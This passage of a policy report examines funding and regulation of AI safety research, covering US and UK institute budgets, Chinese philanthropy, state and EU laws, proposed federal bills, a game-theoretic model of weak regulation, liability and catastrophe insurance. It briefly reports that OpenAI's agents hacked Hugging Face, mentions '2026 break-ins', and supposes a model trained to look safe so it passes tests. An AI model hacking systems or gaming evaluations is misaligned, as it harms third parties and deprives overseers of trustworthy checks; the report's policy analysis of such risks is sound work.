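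NIST has made similarly mixed changes to its consortium of outside organisations that work on AI. In May 2026 it dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it new goals of innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). In the same relaunch, NIST restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

### Bills to give CAISI more

Members of both parties want to write CAISI into law, which would make it harder for a later president to close the center. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would do this and give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but according to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Senators from both parties had introduced their own bill in February, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators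 Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing in July that CAISI could use more money, partly because it must compete with companies for staff. OpenAI had disclosed that week that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Obernolte cited this as a reason for urgency. As in the nuclear industry, a frightening event strengthened the case for public spending. But AP still reported CAISI's budget as $10 million in November.

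### Britain's larger institute

According to an opinion article in Mint, UK AISI received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. At that rate, the £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, so it is presumably meant to cover several years.

American reports are roughly consistent with the annual figure. AP writes that CAISI gets about an eighth as much as its British counterpart, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one but includes the loan in CAISI's budget, which implies nearly $90 million for the British institute. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. Since Britain has no company comparable in size to OpenAI or Anthropic, the difference must come from politicians' spending decisions rather than domestic capability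 investment.

Britain also supports researchers outside UK AISI, for example through ARIA's programme on mathematical approaches to safety. That work would continue even if the institute changed direction.

### China without independent donors

Chinese researchers depend much more on the state. In October 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, reported that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". The country's 539 billionaires could afford to fund it, but a 2016 law puts charity under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly support approved causes such as health and education.

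Another 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or find an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities oversee the system. Many Chinese non-profits had received 80–90% of their funding from abroad, but within a few years 80–90% came from inside China.

Total Chinese giving is also smaller, at about $21 billion in 2023 compared with $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety, equal to 0.04–0.11% of American giving. The same fraction of Chinese giving would be about $9–23 million a year, which could support a small independent field. The lack of money therefore seems to come more from the rules and donors' priorities than from the size of Chinese charity.

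That leaves safety work to large state-backed institutions that also do other work. Shanghai AI Lab has a safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it also builds its own language models. China's counterpart to the safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people employed elsewhere, with no separate staff or budget. A young researcher in the West can join a non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a frontier lab cares about, but ChinaTalk reports that a graduate in China who is worried about AI risk will usually have to find another job.

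But China publishes plenty of safety papers, and its output has grown much faster than America's. State-funded universities can evidently publish a lot without charitable donors. The shortage of independent money probably affects which questions researchers pursue more than how many papers they write. American researchers would face the reverse problem if public grants shrank, since more of them would have to study what companies and donors want.

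### Has output fallen?

The total number of safety papers is too crude a measure to show the effect of the American cuts. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 30% of American safety papers depend on federal grants and the government cancels a tenth of those grants. If every affected paper disappears, American output falls by 3%. Americans contributed to 21% of the world's safety articles in ETO's count, so world output falls by about 0.6%. Even a loss several times larger would be invisible in a conference count where safety's share rose by more than a third in a year.

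Looking at American papers alone would help, but their share of the world total could be misleading. Of the ten countries ETO lists, the United States had the slowest growth between 2019 and 2024, and France, the next slowest, grew by 109%. America was already losing share before Trump returned to office, so further losses in the next few years may only continue that trend.

A better comparison would use changes in growth rates, much as Dugoua did for CFC substitutes. American safety articles had been growing by about 11% a year and British ones by about 17%. If American growth fell to 5% while British growth stayed the same, researchers could look for the cause by checking whether other American AI papers had slowed too. If they had slowed equally, the cause would probably be something that affected all American AI research, such as general science cuts. If only safety papers had slowed,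 a loss of support for safety would be more plausible. ETO's published figures end in 2024, so they provide only the baseline for this comparison.

The evidence so far shows only that the number of safety papers did not fall in the first year or so after the cuts, while CAISI's public output fell. The cancelled grants probably harmed research on misinformation and deepfakes more than research on controlling advanced models. This doesn't show that safety research can do without governments, because federal funding for the narrow kind of safety research doesn't seem to have fallen much, so companies and donors had little lost support to replace.

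### Data that would show a delayed effect

Grant cuts take time to affect publications. A professor who loses a grant can often complete a nearly finished paper, but may not be able to take on a new doctoral student. A student who would have started in autumn 2025 might not have published much before 2027 or 2028. A delay like the 3.7 years that Popp found for energy patents would put the main effect of the April 2025 cancellations near the end of 2028, though it could come sooner because AI researchers publish faster than energy inventors patent.

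Researchers could detect the effect sooner from paper acknowledgements, where authors usually name their NSF grants. They could match these against Grant Witness's database of terminated and suspended grants, then compare the later output of safety groups that lost a grant with that of similar groups that kept theirs. A good starting point would be the 804 safety papers from 2026 with no visible link to a safety organisation or funder.

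The same records could show whether other funders filled the gap. If fewer papers listed NSF funding and more listed funding from companies or charities, while the total number of papers held steady, private money would have replaced public money. Researchers could also check whether work had moved away from topics that companies avoid, such as model organisms.

An agency can shrink a field without cancelling any grants, by funding fewer new projects as old ones end. But counting new safety grants by keyword has become unreliable. The NSF's *Super Intelligence* page now uses "SI" for what is usually called AI research, and applicants who have seen NIST delete "AI safety" from its agreements may avoid the phrase. A search for "AI safety" could therefore show a steep fall even if the research continued, so anyone counting grants will have to read the project descriptions.

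## Do regulation, liability and insurance lead companies to do more safety research?

In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration on a deadline of December 31, 2026 for forming internal teams and hiring external auditors to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor can find out whether a company's safeguards work, but the agreement doesn't require the company to develop better ones.

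A rule can increase safety research by requiring companies to do it. It can also make the research worthwhile, by setting a standard that existing methods can't meet or by making accidents more expensive. Limits on CFCs, for example, made it worthwhile to research substitutes. But if a company can comply by describing what it already does, the rule creates paperwork without increasing research.

### What the current rules require

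The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can comply. Under the code, they should write a safety framework, report on each model and, usually, use outside evaluators.

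The Act doesn't require companies to do a minimum amount of research. Its duty to reduce risk could still lead them to do research if no known method reduces a risk far enough, but under the code each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. The code comes closest to requiring research where it asks for open-ended testing, in which testers look for behavior that nobody has predicted.

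California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on computing about every 13 minutes, at the rate estimated earlier for the third quarter of 2026.

California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, which the company writes and can later weaken if it publishes its reasons. Promising an ambitious research programme therefore carries a legal risk that a company can avoid by promising very little. SB 53 also provides for planning a public computing cluster that could support safety research, but the state would have to pay for it.

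New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. These state laws govern how companies manage and disclose risk, and none reserves money or computing power for research.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and a board committee receives the results. Companies promise to fix the problems they find, which may sometimes require research. But the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so a model could pass one company's audit and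 fail another's.

When no good test exists, companies may have to do research to develop one. A requirement to use state-of-the-art evaluations should therefore increase research on evaluations, which companies already had commercial reasons to do. The requirement gives them much less reason to work on model organisms or safety by design.

### What has changed since the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress doesn't meet until January. By early December, companies' federal obligations hadn't changed, but members of Congress had proposed much stricter ones.

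*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards.

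The SAFE AI Act would probably increase safety research the most, although it doesn't appear to require a minimum amount of it. If a lab loses $20 million in profit for each day that a model waits for approval, a safety method that gets the model approved 30 days sooner is worth $600 million. This incentive exists only if the lab can't already meet the standard and can't pass the tests by training the model to look safe.

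The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities or the resources they put into developing them. That could leave safety researchers more time with each generation of models. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In Gan's scenario, a lab's computing power doubles every six months, so it would have grown eightfold by then.

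Who writes the standard also matters. In a September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups asked for the government rather than the companies to set standards. A company has little reason to write a standard that it would need years of research to meet. But officials who know less than the company could demand something useless or impossible.

None of these bills is likely to pass easily. President Trump can veto them, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, an override would need 11 more senators and about 31 more House members. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the threat of a veto could produce lighter rules that address the main concerns without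 holding back innovation.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, to remain the baseline for companies. Congress can still hold hearings without the president's consent. Wiblin suggests asking companies under oath which models they are training and how much computing power they are using. Members could also ask how much of that computing power goes to safety research. Only Anthropic has published this figure, and only for one week.

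### Has anyone measured an effect?

There appears to be no causal study of how these rules affect safety research. The easiest effect to look for is the publication of safety frameworks, but many came before the laws. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the deadline they and other companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul. SB 53 therefore mostly made an existing practice compulsory. It may still stop companies from dropping the practice, which has some value given that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

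Measuring the effect on research will be difficult because nearly all the rules apply to the same few companies. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Researchers would ideally compare companies just above these thresholds with companies just below them, but there are too few of either. The 2026 break-ins also make the effect of the rules harder to measure, because they frightened companies and politicians at the same time.

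Researchers could get better evidence by counting the kinds of evaluations in companies' reports on new models before and after the EU's obligations began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. They could also use job advertisements to compare, over the same periods, hiring of people who design new safety methods with hiring of people who document old ones. If only the second group grew after each deadline, the laws would probably be producing more paperwork rather than more research.

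### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A badly placed rule can even reduce safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a medical assistant. The general developer first brings the product to a safety level g, and the specialist then adds d, for a final level of g + d. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies divide the revenue.

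In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's costs equal the square of its own contribution. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

general developer: (g + d)/2 − g²

specialist: (g + d)/2 − d²

Without regulation, each company contributes until one more unit of safety costs as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each contributes 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50 and each earns about 0.19.

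Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.40, which is below the product's current 0.50. The general developer knows that the specialist has to reach 0.40 even if the developer contributes nothing. It can therefore stop contributing and still collect half of 0.40. Its profit rises from 0.19 to 0.20, while the final safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

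The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Minimum safety level required | General developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety level | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 from the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
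| 0.40 from the general developer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 from the general developer and 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the two companies split the revenue equally, a safety minimum imposed only on the specialist makes the product less safe when that minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the general developer earns more by contributing as before. Above it, the product has to be safer than it was without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, such a range exists for every revenue split that gives both companies a share.

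A stricter rule on the specialist raises safety, but the general developer then leaves nearly all the safety work to the specialist, whose profit disappears in the table. A specialist in that position would presumably demand a larger share of the revenue or leave the market. Regulating the general developer as well prevents this. Even a minimum of 0.25 would undo the damage from the 0.40 rule, because the specialist would then voluntarily add another 0.25.

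In the last row, regulation makes both companies richer. Each company's safety work benefits both, but a company acting alone counts only its own half of the benefit. They could promise each other more safety work, but the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. A legal minimum makes the promise credible, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

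The state laws on frontier models put their duties on the general developer, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires in the model. A government that exempted general developers and regulated only uses such as medicine or hiring would run more risk of this effect. The model is limited because it treats safety as a level that companies can buy and assumes that safety work always raises revenue. Nobody has shown that the effect occurs in a real AI market.

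### Making companies pay for harm

Liability leaves the choice of safety measures to the company but makes accidents more expensive. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. According to National Law Review, another draft, the CLAIM Act, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. Breaking into another company's computers would be an example.

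Some kinds of liability encourage more safety research than others. Under a negligence rule, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and it usually judges this by the precautions available at the time. A company that used every standard safeguard may owe nothing, so it gains little from inventing a better one. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so research that prevents accidents reduces what it owes.

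Even strict liability gives companies a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the most the company can expect to lose is $100 million a year. Research that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $50 million a year to the company. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

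### Compulsory insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes to strengthen this incentive by making frontier developers buy insurance against catastrophes. Insurance by itself can make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents, but the paper argues that it can still reduce harm if the insurer does enough to prevent accidents. The insurer can inspect the company, charge more for riskier behavior, refuse cover or pay for safety research.

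The proposal favors a single specialized insurer for the few major developers, ideally one owned by its customers (a mutual). This could reduce the spillover problem. In the earlier example, a safety method costing $100 million was worth $60 million to each of five labs. If those gains are savings on accident claims, an insurer covering all five labs would save $300 million and could profitably fund the research. Five competing insurers, each covering one lab, would save only $60 million each, so none could profitably fund it alone.

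The mandate's effect depends heavily on its details. Insurers competing for customers may charge too little for the risk. A company could also satisfy the law without any independent check by setting up its own insurance subsidiary, known as a captive. The proposal would therefore ban pure captives. It would also limit the mandate to catastrophic risks, since customers and ordinary liability already put some pressure on companies to prevent routine accidents.

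#### When insurers have paid for research

Insurers have paid for safety research in industries where accidents are common. In the 19th century, owners of New England textile mills formed mutual insurers that inspected factories and promoted sprinklers. Their successor, FM, still runs a fire-research laboratory. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. Both kinds of insurer see enough claims to learn which precautions work, and they save money when their customers adopt those precautions.

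Insurers have no such record for rare catastrophes. If the yearly risk is one in 1,000, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 99.0%, and research that halves the risk raises that chance to 99.5%. An insurer would need centuries of claims to notice the difference, so it would have to set its prices using evaluations, expert judgment and smaller incidents such as the 2026 break-ins.

The insurer's losses are also limited. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, suppose the policy pays at most $10 billion. The insurer then expects to pay $10 million a year per company, and halving the risk saves it $5 million. If it insured five similar companies with independent risks, halving the risk at all five would save it $25 million a year, but that is still 1% of the $2.5 billion society would save.

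A higher policy limit would help if anyone could afford to provide it. Governments could also require the insurer to spend part of its premiums on research, but this set-aside would have the classification problems described earlier.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI than cars or factories are. If an accident at an American reactor costs more than its operator's insurance covers, all reactor operators must contribute, so each has a financial interest in the safety of the others. This shared liability may have made operators more careful, but when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission halved its research budget in the 1980s, the industry did not replace the money.

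Insurance may still be most useful for catastrophes, as the proposal argues, because customers put the least pressure on companies over these risks and people are most likely to ignore them. Even an insurer that funds no research could lead companies to do more of it by refusing to cover a model without better evidence of safety. That would work much like a regulator's standard, provided the insurer was willing to turn away one of its few customers.

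### Does compliance take researchers away from research?

Critics of regulation object that it diverts scarce safety researchers into paperwork. If a lab with 50 safety researchers moves ten of them to writing reports and answering auditors' questions, it loses a fifth of its safety research, even though its safety staff hasn't changed and its safety spending may have risen. The Orange Book's documentation requirements created similar extra work.

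Regulation can also favor large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 25% for one earning $20 million. Small companies might leave the market, and the remaining companies would face less competition. Fist and colleagues want any new policy to avoid concentrating power in a few companies, and to impose low costs if the feared risks don't appear.

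The best answer to the concern that large companies could use regulation to burden small ones is to exempt the small ones. The framework behind a draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test matters because a well-funded lab can build a dangerous model before it has much revenue. Limits like these prevent a large company from using the rule to burden a start-up, although the large company may still benefit in other ways. For example, Anthropic's bill would override some state laws, so Anthropic wouldn't have to meet several sets of requirements.

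Exempting small companies doesn't stop large ones, which do much of the safety research, from diverting researchers away from it. Lawyers and ordinary engineers can do some of the reporting, but outside evaluators need people who understand how advanced models fail. McAleese estimated in 2025 that only about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. If the auditors for each of the accord's six companies hired 20 of them, the field would lose a fifth of its technical researchers to auditing, at least until it could train more.

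Some of that work would still help research. An evaluator who examines several labs may notice a failure that none of them has studied, and a published incident report gives outside researchers a real case to work on. Fist and colleagues expect that more disclosure about automated AI research would improve other scientists' work on alignment and security. A report that only confirms the company followed its own procedures is much less useful to researchers.

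Governments can reduce the diversion by accepting one technical report for several laws and by asking for test data instead of descriptions of procedures. They can also pay to train evaluators before audits become compulsory. The companies' December 31 deadline is less than a month after the announcement, so any auditors they hire will almost certainly come from the existing pool.
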